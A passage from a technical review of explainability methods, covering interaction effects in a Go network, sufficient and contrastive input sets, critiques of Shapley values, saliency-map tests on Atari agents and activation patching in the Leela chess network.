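With this procedure, 80% to 85% of the effects were negligible, but most of the notable ones involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues wanted smaller patterns to teach to players, because a shape of eight stones is unlikely to recur in another game. They attribute the large patterns to the masks, which can remove all five chosen white stones and leave all five black ones, whereas the two sides have similar numbers of stones in real games. They averaged the output over boards with the same difference in stone counts and found that the average levelled off when the difference was large.

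Levelling off creates high-order interactions. If one extra white stone raises the score by 1 and further ones add nothing, then on boards where only white stones vary, the score is an OR, which has nonzero dividends of every order. The paper's derivation is less convincing. It approximates the curve with terms up to the square of the number of stones and concludes that the squared term makes effects grow with order. But a curve with only those terms has zero dividends for every group of three or more stones, so the high-order interactions must come from parts of the curve that the approximation omits.

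To correct for the levelling off, Zhou and colleagues subtract a separate shift for each of the 11 possible differences in numbers. Each shift starts at the average output for that difference, and the fitting procedure adjusts it to reduce the total effect size. They also describe an extra penalty on effects of six to ten stones, with a weight of 5. The revised method found much weaker effects for large groups. Across 50 positions, more than 90% of the effects were small, and each position typically had about 100 to 250 notable ones.

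The correction can also remove real effects. Suppose each white stone adds 1 to the network's output and each black stone subtracts 1, whatever else is on the board. The average output for boards with the same difference in stone numbers (white minus black) is then that difference. Subtracting this average leaves 0 on every board, so no stone has a corrected effect, although every stone changes the network's original output. The corrected effects describe how a board's output compares with the average for boards with the same difference, rather than the output itself.

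### How much the penalties contribute

There are 2,046 possible effects, half of them ANDs and half ORs, but only 1,023 outputs to match besides v(∅). By a standard result about linear programs, some solution with the smallest total always has at least half of the effects exactly zero, even if the outputs are random numbers. The baseline for the 80% to 85% is therefore at least 50%, and the noise allowance and the shifts raise it further. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would help to show how much of the remaining sparsity comes from training, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control.

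Summarising 1,024 outputs accurately with 100 to 250 effects would still be a useful four- to tenfold reduction. But the reported match is hard to interpret because the approximation formula sums all the effects, not just the notable ones. With all of them included, algebra guarantees a close match once we add the shifts back, and only the noise terms can cause an error. A stronger test would delete the small effects and measure the remaining error.

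The evidence for low order has a similar weakness. The comparison of group sizes seems to test the shifts and the extra penalty together, and a procedure that penalizes large groups more heavily will make their effects look weaker. Results with the shifts alone would be better evidence about the network.

### What ten stones can show about a full board

Keeping the other stones in place avoids nearly empty boards, but it also hides their part in the interactions. The effect of three chosen stones is the sum of the dividends of every group made up of those three and any subset of the fixed stones. A capture that needs three chosen stones and two fixed ones therefore appears as a three-stone effect, although it involves five. There are also about 17 trillion ways to choose ten stones from a board with 100, and a different choice can change the effect of the same three stones because it changes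 which others are absent during the test.

Even a perfect match on all 1,024 boards would not show how the network computes its output. One network could compute an OR by counting stones and checking whether the count is above zero, while another could look for each stone separately. Their outputs and effects would be identical, so telling them apart requires looking at the computations inside the network.

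### Shapes that players could and could not interpret

Since 100 to 250 effects are too many for a player to learn from, Zhou and colleagues looked for combinations of stones that occur in several of them. They score each combination with a formula from Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*:

score of T = sum over all groups S containing T of (|T| / |S|) × (AND effect of S + OR effect of S)

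A pair therefore receives two thirds of any three-stone effect that includes both its stones. The formula gives the ordinary Shapley value for a single stone, but for larger combinations it leaves out every effect that involves only some of their stones.

With guidance from professional players, the researchers marked 50 combinations and computed their scores. Some results made sense to the players. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a combination lowered White's score, and the players agreed that the stone was a low-value move. In another, a combination scored higher with one white stone than with a different one. The players explained that the first stone protected four others.

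Other results confused the players. In one position, a combination of three stones scored +1.00 for White, while another that shared two of those stones scored −1.15. In a different game, a black stone was a low-value move according to the scores, but the players thought it was valuable. Zhou and colleagues present these conflicts as possible new insights into Go. The conflicts could also be errors of the network or artifacts of the method.

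The scoring formula is a likely source of such products, because comparing a combination's score with and without a stone doesn't measure what the stone adds. Suppose white stones 1 and 2 have a joint effect of +1, and stone 3 adds 5 on its own without interacting with anything. The pair scores 1, but all three together score 0 because no single effect includes all of them. Stone 3 would therefore look like a wasted move, although it is worth more than the other two combined. Removing it and running the network again would show its value.

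The scores also depend on how the procedure splits the output. In a three-input OR, each pair scores −1/3 if we use only AND effects and +2/3 if we use the single OR effect. Single-input scores don't depend on the split, because they always equal the Shapley values.

The players' agreement is also weak evidence because they were authors of the paper and interpreted scores they had already seen. A better test would be asking other players to predict the scores in advance and comparing their success with chance.

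By January 2026, Zhou and colleagues had posted no revised version. Zheng and colleagues returned to KataGo in a 2025 ICML paper and reported that their scores agree with players' understanding. They also added measures of how far a combination acts as a unit. On small networks trained to compute known sums of ANDs, one measure averaged 0.95 for combinations that always acted together and 0.01 for those that never did. This checks the measure against a known answer, but only for functions made of ANDs.

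### The claim that networks encode few interactions

The Go study relies on a broader claim that well-trained networks encode only a small number of interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a version of it under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some maximum number of inputs.
- The average output rises as more inputs are present.
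- The average output doesn't fall too steeply as inputs are removed.

Under these conditions, they derive an upper limit on the number of notable interactions of each order. The limit grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs, whereas the number of possible groups grows exponentially. The limit is much weaker if the positive and negative effects within an order nearly cancel.

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. In about 85% to 90% of the sentences, the average output rose steadily with the number of words. The models averaged 29 to 51 notable interactions per sentence out of a possible 1,024, while the calculated limits averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that broke the condition about rising output had more interactions, but still only 43 to 80. To explain these exceptions, Ren and colleagues suggest that the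 models were not fully trained on such varied sentences. This explanation makes the condition hard to refute, since any exception can be attributed to incomplete training.

The conditions suit image classification better than Go. A classifier's confidence that a photograph contains a dog should usually rise as more of the photograph becomes visible. But the output in the Go study is White's log-odds of winning. A larger mask adds white and black stones in equal numbers on average, so there is no reason to expect the log-odds to rise, and the effects of the two colours are also likely to cancel. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to check whether the value network meets the conditions, and they measure sparsity directly instead.

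Ren and colleagues list cases in which interactions are not sparse, including random noise, large ORs, periodic functions and parity. They reply that small noise can be removed and that an OR can count as one concept, which is the reason for separating OR effects. They set parity aside because it is not a typical classification task. Excluding it is reasonable for recognising dogs, but less so for games and formal rules, where one change can reverse the answer. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), from the same group, acknowledge in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that a lack of generalisation remains an obstacle to the claim, and they look for interactions that different networks share.

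### Recovering the rules of formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema offer a more direct test, because a grammar specifies which symbols depend on each other. Their classifiers, which tell valid strings from corrupted ones without error even on test data, have a single layer of 20 hidden units. There were three languages:

- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols must match.
- **Brackets:** round and square brackets must be correctly nested, as in ([])().
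- **Palindromes:** the second half mirrors the first in capital letters, as in abBA.

For each symbol, the researchers rank its interactions with all the others and record the position of its true partner. A score of 1 means the partner always comes first, and random rankings score about 0.5.

They compare the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices with Archipelago, Integrated Hessians and Group Ablation, which measures the change in output when both symbols are replaced together. These are the scores for brackets under five replacement rules:

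| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Symbols from valid strings | Independent symbols | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | – | – |

Scores depended most on the replacement rule. Changing it raised the Shapley interaction index from 0.56, barely better than chance, to a perfect score, whereas the first three methods in the table differed by at most 0.13 under any one rule. Plain second derivatives, which need no replacement, scored only 0.41.

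The rule that exchanges bracket types works so well because it preserves the structure of the string. Turning one round bracket into a square one makes the string invalid, and only changing its partner too makes it valid again. For a perfect classifier, the four-term interaction with everything else present is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for partners and 1 for any other pair. If symbols are replaced with zeros instead, and the network rejects every string with a missing symbol, the task becomes an AND of all the symbols and every pair has the same interaction.

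The same arithmetic explains Archipelago's poor result. Every pair of brackets has a nonzero interaction, so Archipelago's merging step can put the whole string into one group and give all the pairs the same score. Group Ablation scored perfectly, even though its printed formula is the fall in output, which is 0 for partner brackets and 1 for other pairs. The ranking must therefore have treated a small fall as a strong interaction.

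This language is also a clear exception to sparsity, even though its rule can be described in one sentence. With the exchange rule, a perfect classifier's output for a string of ten brackets has 1,024 nonzero dividends, and 781 of them exceed the 5% threshold that Ren and colleagues use for language models.

Perfect accuracy on brackets doesn't prove that a network relies on the grammar, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that such a network must be relying on it. They corrupt a string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could reach 100% accuracy by counting, without tracking the nesting. But a counting network would still accept ()() after we exchange the types of its first and last brackets, which gives [)(], so it would often rank the true partner level with other brackets. The perfect scores under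 the exchange rule are therefore better evidence than accuracy that the network learned nesting.

The best replacement rule varied between languages. On palindromes, Group Ablation and both Shapley indices scored 1.00 with symbols from valid strings and below 0.5 with zeros. On the identity rule, switching from symbols from valid strings to symbols from corrupted ones raised Archipelago's score from 0.24 to 1.00 but lowered Group Ablation's from 1.00 to 0.53. Only the two Shapley indices scored 1.00 with both.

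The researchers then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They measured how highly each word's interaction with its grammatical parent, such as a noun's with the verb that governs it, ranked among that word's interactions. Zeros, the worst choice for brackets and palindromes, gave some of the best results, with 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.74 for Shapley-Taylor. Independent symbols gave 0.71 and 0.70. There is no known correct answer for this task, because RoBERTa may not use grammatical parents in this way. A replacement rule that recovers a formal grammar perfectly may also not be right for natural language.

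## Sets of inputs that settle the output

Scores for single inputs, pairs and larger groups all depend on what replaces a removed input, and in the bracket language this choice determined whether the methods recovered the rule. Another family of methods returns sets of inputs instead of scores. These methods cover every value that the inputs outside the set could take, so they don't need a replacement value.

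### Sufficient and contrastive sets

A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take, and releasing any one of them would allow the output to change. A set is contrastive if changing its members while holding all other inputs fixed can alter the output, and no smaller part of the set could do the same.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a sufficient set to explain why the model gave this output, and a contrastive set to explain why it didn't give another. A sufficient set can also be written as a rule, such as "if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, the output is 1". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls sufficient sets abductive explanations and lists two older names, sufficient reasons and prime implicant explanations. The last name comes from 2018 work by Andy Shih,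 Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives an example in which input 1 is a switch. The model outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. When all three inputs are 1, the sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The second is sufficient because x₂ and x₃ are both 1, so changing x₁ does not change the output. The contrastive sets are {2} and {1, 3}.

Each sufficient set shares at least one input with each contrastive set. If they had no input in common, we could alter the output by changing the contrastive set while holding the sufficient set fixed, but the sufficient set guarantees the output. Conversely, any set that shares an input with every contrastive set guarantees the output, because the inputs outside it can't include a whole contrastive set. The sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share an input with every contrastive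 set, and by the same argument, the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that share an input with every sufficient set. "Minimal" means that no input can be left out, so sufficient sets for the same output can differ in size.

Marques-Silva and Huang trace this relationship to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) formally states one consequence, that an input belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. Papers in this field call such an input relevant and any other input irrelevant.

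These are the sets for the three-input cases, the switch, and the function that needs at least two inputs:

| Function | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| OR | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Parity | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| Switch | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | {2}, {1, 3} |
| At least two | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |

The sets distinguish AND from OR, which Shapley values can't do, but they don't distinguish AND from parity. For AND and parity, the contrastive sets show only the effect of changing one input, as occlusion scores do.

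Sufficient and contrastive sets can leave out how inputs interact. In the bracket language, changing any one bracket in ([])() makes the string invalid, so each symbol is a contrastive set by itself and the whole string is the only sufficient set. An AND of six inputs has the same sets. These sets are correct for a perfect classifier, but they don't show which bracket closes which.

For on/off inputs like these, an input is a contrastive set by itself exactly when its occlusion score is nonzero, provided a removed input can take its other value. Larger contrastive sets cover cases that occlusion misses. In the checkmate where two pieces guard h7, the bishop and the rook on h1 form a contrastive set if we may only remove pieces.

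The choice of allowed changes matters as much for sufficient sets as the replacement rule does for scores. If the other squares can hold anything, a set that guarantees checkmate must include every square from which an enemy piece could capture the checking piece, even if all those squares are empty. Allowing only valid inputs can instead make a set sufficient even though the model ignores the features in it. In the language containing only 00 and 11, for example, the second symbol is a sufficient set for a model that uses only the first.

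### Finding the sets with a logic solver

To check whether a set of inputs guarantees the output, a program translates the model into logical constraints, then adds the requirements that the inputs in the set keep their current values and that the output is different. A solver searches for values that satisfy all these constraints. If none exist, the set guarantees the output. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample.

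A simple procedure finds one sufficient set with one check per input. It starts with every input held and releases them in turn, holding an input again if releasing it allows the output to change. For the switch, releasing input 1 leaves the output fixed, but then releasing either input 2 or input 3 allows it to change, so the result is {2, 3}. If we try input 3 first, the result is {1, 2}. A user who receives only one set may not realise that it depends on the order of the checks.

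*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that both kinds of set correspond to standard objects in logic. A sufficient set is a smallest group of input values that contradicts a different output, and a contrastive set is a smallest group whose removal ends the contradiction. Researchers could therefore reuse existing programs to find these sets. The paper also reports that finding a sufficient set takes more solver calls than finding a contrastive one. A single counterexample helps more in finding a contrastive set because every input it leaves unchanged can stay fixed.

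The difficulty of each check depends on the model. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) handles ordered lists of if-then rules, which are easy to write as logic. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all contrastive sets in polynomial time, but listing all sufficient sets has no such guarantee. A function that needs at least five of ten inputs has 252 sufficient sets when all ten are present.

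Finding these sets is much harder for neural networks. In a network of ReLU units, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so each one adds a two-way choice to the solver's search and can double the number of combinations. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reduces the work by first computing contrastive sets and then finding the smallest set that includes at least one input from each. This last step is also hard in theory, but modern solvers can often do it.

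According to Wäldchen and colleagues, finding small sufficient sets for general networks is NP-hard even approximately, so no known method is fast in every case. Their Frank-Wolfe search for Connect Four therefore does not guarantee finding a small sufficient set. When limited to a few disc colours, it tended to find either all three discs in the winning line or none. The search also allows a colour to be partly visible, and rounding the result to fully visible or hidden sometimes changed the agent's move. In those cases, the colours it returned were not sufficient even for the agent it was explaining.

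Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, consider logical checks unlikely to scale to large datasets and models, despite recent progress. Two of them had themselves written the earlier papers in favour of these methods.

### Why a Sudoku cell must be 6

Solvers work best when the rules are already written as constraints, as in Sudoku, where each row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Bart Bogaerts and colleagues introduced step-wise explanations for such problems in 2020. Each step derives something new, such as the digit in one cell, from a small set of known facts and rules.

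For example, suppose a grid contains these ten clues, where r7c8 is the cell in row 7 and column 8:

- r7c2 = 2, r7c5 = 4, r7c8 = 3, r7c9 = 1
- r1c7 = 5, r4c7 = 7
- r8c8 = 8, r9c9 = 9
- r8c1 = 6, r9c4 = 6

The cell r7c7 must be 6. The bottom-right box needs a 6, but rows 8 and 9 already have one each, and the box's other two cells in row 7 contain 3 and 1. This argument uses four clues (the two 6s, the 3 and the 1) and three rules (for row 8, row 9 and the box). If we drop any one of these seven, the other six allow another digit in r7c7.

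The same conclusion also follows by elimination. Row 7 contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, column 7 contains 5 and 7, and the box contains 8 and 9, so only 6 is left. This argument uses eight clues and three rules, and again all of them are needed. Both sets are sufficient, although the first has seven members and this one has eleven.

A program finds such a set by adding the statement "r7c7 is not 6" to the clues and rules, which makes the puzzle impossible, and then removing clues and rules for as long as the puzzle stays impossible. The procedure is the same as for a classifier, except that the explanation now includes the puzzle's rules. If it listed only the clues, the reader would have to work out why the 6 in row 8 matters.

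People may reasonably disagree about which argument is easier, because the first is shorter but the second requires only crossing off digits. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives two explanations for a single Sudoku cell and describes each by a list of measurable features, so that a program can compare them according to a user's preferences. Logic alone doesn't determine which of the sufficient sets a person will find most helpful.

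### Anchors

Anchors uses sampling instead of a solver to find a set of inputs that nearly always preserves the model's answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, published it in 2018. The precision of a set is the probability that the answer stays the same when the inputs in the set are held fixed and the others take sampled values. Anchors accepts a set if sampling establishes, with high enough confidence, that its precision is above a threshold such as 95%. Among the sets that pass, it prefers those whose rule applies to the most examples.

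Sampling works with any model that can be run, and the computation needed to check one set doesn't depend on the size of the network's logical description. If 59 random samples all give the original answer, we can be 95% confident that the precision is at least 95%. A full search needs more samples because it compares many sets.

Precision depends on the replacement rule. When the output is 1 or 0 and the original answer is 1, the precision of S is v(S) with sampled replacements. If we replace all five inputs of an OR with fair coin tosses, the output is 1 in 31 of 32 cases, or about 97%. The empty set therefore passes the threshold, and the explanation is a rule with no conditions. For parity, every incomplete set has a precision of exactly 1/2, so precision can't guide a search that adds inputs one at a time.

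Marques-Silva and Huang object that rules from Anchors may be unsound, meaning that the model gives a different answer for some input that fits the rule. Such exceptions are to be expected with a 95% threshold. They may be acceptable for a film review, where they could be strange sentences, but in chess the one exception could be the defender's only good reply.

### The case against Shapley values

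Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that an importance score should at least agree with the sets, with a score of 0 for irrelevant inputs and a nonzero score for relevant ones. Shapley values violate both conditions. In the switch example, input 1 is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0 when coin tosses replace removed inputs, because knowing it raises the average output by 1/4 when input 2 is the only other known input and lowers it by 1/4 when input 3 is.

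One of their examples has four inputs. The output is 1 if exactly two of the first three inputs are 1 and the fourth is also 1. In the case to explain, all four inputs are 1, so the output is 0. The only sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}, because fixing those inputs at 1 guarantees an output of 0. Changing any one of them changes the output to 1, so the contrastive sets are {1}, {2} and {3}. Input 4 is irrelevant because it is in none of these sets.

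The average output, with coin tosses for the removed inputs, is:

| Number of inputs 1–3 kept | Input 4 removed | Input 4 kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Keeping input 4 raises the average in every row but the last. Its Shapley value is 0.17, while inputs 1, 2 and 3 each score −0.12, so the irrelevant input has the largest score in absolute value. Replacing removed inputs with 0 doesn't help, since input 4 then scores 0.25 and the others −0.08.

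Occlusion matches the sets here. With coin tosses, it gives 0 to input 4 and −1/2 to each of the others. The Shapley value goes wrong because it also averages over cases in which some of the first three inputs are missing. But occlusion does not always work, because it gives 0 to every input of OR even though all of them are relevant.

To find out how common such conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outscores a relevant one for at least one prediction. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input has the highest score, as in the example above. These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 predictions has a conflict. If each recorded conflict is one prediction, the conflicts affect about 10% and 0.16% of all predictions.

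Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that these conflicts exist for functions with any larger number of inputs. They construct many examples, but their lower bounds on the number of such functions are loose. For irrelevant inputs with nonzero scores, the bound is roughly the square root of the total number of functions, a share that shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof shows that adding inputs doesn't remove the problem, but it doesn't establish how often the problem affects trained models.

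*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* separately reports that the SHAP software's ranking of the inputs matched the exact Shapley ranking for only 113 of 3,200 predictions by six small decision trees. A better algorithm could fix these estimation errors, but the conflict with the sets would remain.

### Replies to the case

One objection is that the examples are artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that the number of counterexamples is already vast, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because most Boolean functions look nothing like a model that someone would train. Marques-Silva and colleagues later added a regression example with continuous inputs, which shows that the problem is not confined to Boolean functions, but that example is also constructed.

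A stronger reply is that the two methods measure different things. In the four-input example, learning that input 4 is 1 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive Shapley value correctly reflects this. The sets concern what guarantees or changes the current output of 0, and input 4 does neither. Huang and Marques-Silva reject defending the score by its sign, because input 4 is never necessary for changing the output.

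They are right that someone who wanted to change this output would waste effort on input 4. But calling input 4 irrelevant to the prediction can also mislead a user who plans to change input 1, because that change would not turn the output on if input 4 were 0.

Marques-Silva and colleagues now accept that Shapley values can be useful, and blame the value function for the conflict. They propose a new one:

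v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

An irrelevant input always has a Shapley value of 0, because adding it never turns a set that doesn't guarantee the output into one that does. Adding a relevant input does this for at least one set, so its Shapley value is always positive. In the four-input example, v(S) is 1 when S contains inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise, so those three inputs score 1/3 each and input 4 scores 0.

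This resolves the conflict by making the scores a summary of the sufficient sets, so the scores omit whatever the sets omit. AND and parity now have identical value functions, and therefore identical Harsanyi dividends. OR still has a different value function, but each input scores 1/3 in all three cases. The scores also don't show the direction of an effect, because they can't be negative.

The new scores are also hard to compute exactly. An input scores 0 only if it is irrelevant, so anyone who could compute the scores quickly could also quickly decide whether an input is relevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already pointed out that deciding relevance is NP-complete for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute.

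Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks sets of features against a sample of inputs instead of using a solver. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also has the same output. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on several datasets, including Connect Four positions with 42 squares and images of handwritten digits, and report essentially no correlation. They call this conclusive evidence that SHAP is flawed, but scores built on different value functions can disagree even when both are computed correctly, so the comparison can't show which ranking is better.

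The sample can also make a set look sufficient when it isn't. Suppose we hold a few pieces of a chess middlegame fixed, and no other position in the sample has those pieces on the same squares. The set then passes the test because the sample contains no counterexample, even if moving a single pawn outside the set would reverse the output.

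## Comparing legal positions instead of deleting pieces

Occlusion compares a chess position with a copy that lacks one piece, and the copy may be illegal. We can avoid this by comparing the position with another legal one that differs in a way we choose, such as having a bishop on a different square.

The drawback is that the result depends on which position is used for comparison. In the earlier checkmate by a rook on e8, suppose the bishop on d3 is now the only piece guarding the escape square h7. If the bishop were on c2, it would still guard h7 along the same diagonal, and the position would still be mate. If it were on e2, the king could escape. The bishop's square therefore seems to matter in the second comparison but not in the first. Combining the comparisons into one score for the bishop would require a rule for weighting its alternative squares.

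Requiring valid inputs can also make it impossible to change one feature at a time. In the language containing only 00 and 11, the only valid alternative to 11 is 00. If a model outputs the first symbol, this change lowers its output from 1 to 0. But both symbols have changed, so the comparison can't show which one the model uses.

Othello has a milder version of this problem. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, pairs a move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc alone. Every legal Othello move flips at least one disc, so the second move must place a disc elsewhere and flip a different one. The resulting boards therefore differ on at least four squares, although the paper describes the one disc as the only difference between the two moves. The study also uses a second legal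 alternative as a baseline for how much two ordinary legal moves differ.

A legal position may still be unreachable from the current one. For example, moving a chess pawn back one square often gives a legal position, but play can't reach it from the current position. *RACCER* (2023) looks for alternative states that an agent can reach by its own actions. In two small grid games, its alternatives were easier to reach than those from earlier methods, and they helped people predict what the agent would do. This restriction suits someone who wants to know how to get a different result from the current state, but it excludes many comparisons that could show what the agent relies on.

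### Changing the game to test saliency maps

Researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen with high saliency scores, to make claims about an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019). Only three claims had further experimental support, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

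To test claims of this kind, they used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state researchers can change directly. ToyBox then redraws the screen from the new state, so the picture has no blurred patches or missing objects. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and produced maps with Greydanus's method, Iyer's method, and a gradient-based method.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall. In one frame, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways and, separately, mirroring them, with and without the ball and paddle. The tunnel's saliency fell when they shifted the bricks left and rose when they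 shifted them right. When they mirrored the whole scene, the new saliency map was not a mirror image of the original.

This is good evidence that the agent does not respond in the same way to every tunnel. It does not show whether the agent was aiming at the original tunnel, because the test compared maps rather than where the agent sent the ball. The mirrored scenes may also have been unfamiliar, since an agent that always opens its tunnel on the same side would rarely see one on the other side during training.

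In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. One possible reason is that the agent used the score to keep track of its route, since the game is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
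- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

Across 50 samples of 1,000 steps, all four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

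The maps therefore correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but they showed little about how much a particular change would hurt its performance. Some of the harm may also have come from unfamiliar inputs. ToyBox can draw a score that counts down from 3,000, but the agent would never have seen such a score in training.

The third claim was that the agent pays more attention to enemies when they are close. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. One of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.28, which is very unlikely to be chance, so they overstate the result when they describe it as no correlation at all. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04. The reported p-values imply only about 130 observations per enemy, which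 would usually be enough to detect a correlation of −0.28 but not a weak one.

Moving an object can change more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting the player. In chess, moving a knight so that it no longer protects a bishop also makes it attack different squares and may open a line for a rook. The new position is legal, but the change in the engine's evaluation combines all these effects.

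They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives an example from Pong, where the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect, but don't show that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. That paddle follows the ball in the original game, so the two are hard to separate in ordinary play. The researchers built HackAtari, a tool that can break such links by altering the games through the console's memory.

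### Copying activations between two chess positions

Paired positions can also help find where a network stores the information behind a move. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used only the network that proposes moves, without the search that normally accompanies it. After each of its 15 layers, the network has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

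The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third.

For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They discarded illegal positions and any that failed one of these conditions:

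- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%.
- The smaller network's log-odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2.
- The position could not become much better for the player to move.

They chose the remaining position that changed the smaller network's move probabilities least. The aim was to find changes that matter for reasons a simple network does not capture, because noticing those reasons is more likely to require looking ahead. Each pair resembles a contrastive set because its two positions differ by a small change that alters the output.

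The researchers next used activation patching. They ran Leela on both positions and saved the activations from the altered one. They then reran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with the saved ones. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, the replaced activations contained information that the network used to find the move and that differed between the positions.

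In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards had the largest effect, as expected. In the late layers, the landing square of the first move had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became unusually important. Replacing its activations after layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, the average reduction was 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

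The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections between squares. Switching off only the one between those two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than switching off the other 4,095 together. Separately, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when trained on those of a network with random weights.

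These results show where information is located inside the network, but they do not score the pieces on the board. The landing square of a future move may be empty in the current position, in which case its effect can't be the contribution of a piece there. To find out how much the rook or the knight matters to Leela's choice, we would still need to change that piece and measure the output.

Replacing one square's activations at a time can also miss information that the network stores on two squares, just as occlusion misses the importance of a piece that has a backup.

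### How the choice of pair affects the result

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles and alterations that were likely to involve look-ahead. Their results show that Leela uses information about future moves in such puzzles, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The effects were stronger when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The reply landed on that square in 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original collection.

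*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this dependence with the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". If we replace the second "John" with "Mary", the sentence still repeats a name, but a different one. If we replace it with "Anna", no name is repeated. Patching with the first alternative can locate information about which name is repeated, and patching with the second can also locate information about whether any name is repeated.

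Some researchers add random noise to a word's internal representation instead of substituting another word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds evidence that noise puts the model's internal activity outside its normal range, which could make the results unreliable. Substituting another word avoids that problem, but the paper also finds that the choice of which word to replace can greatly affect which parts of the model seem important.

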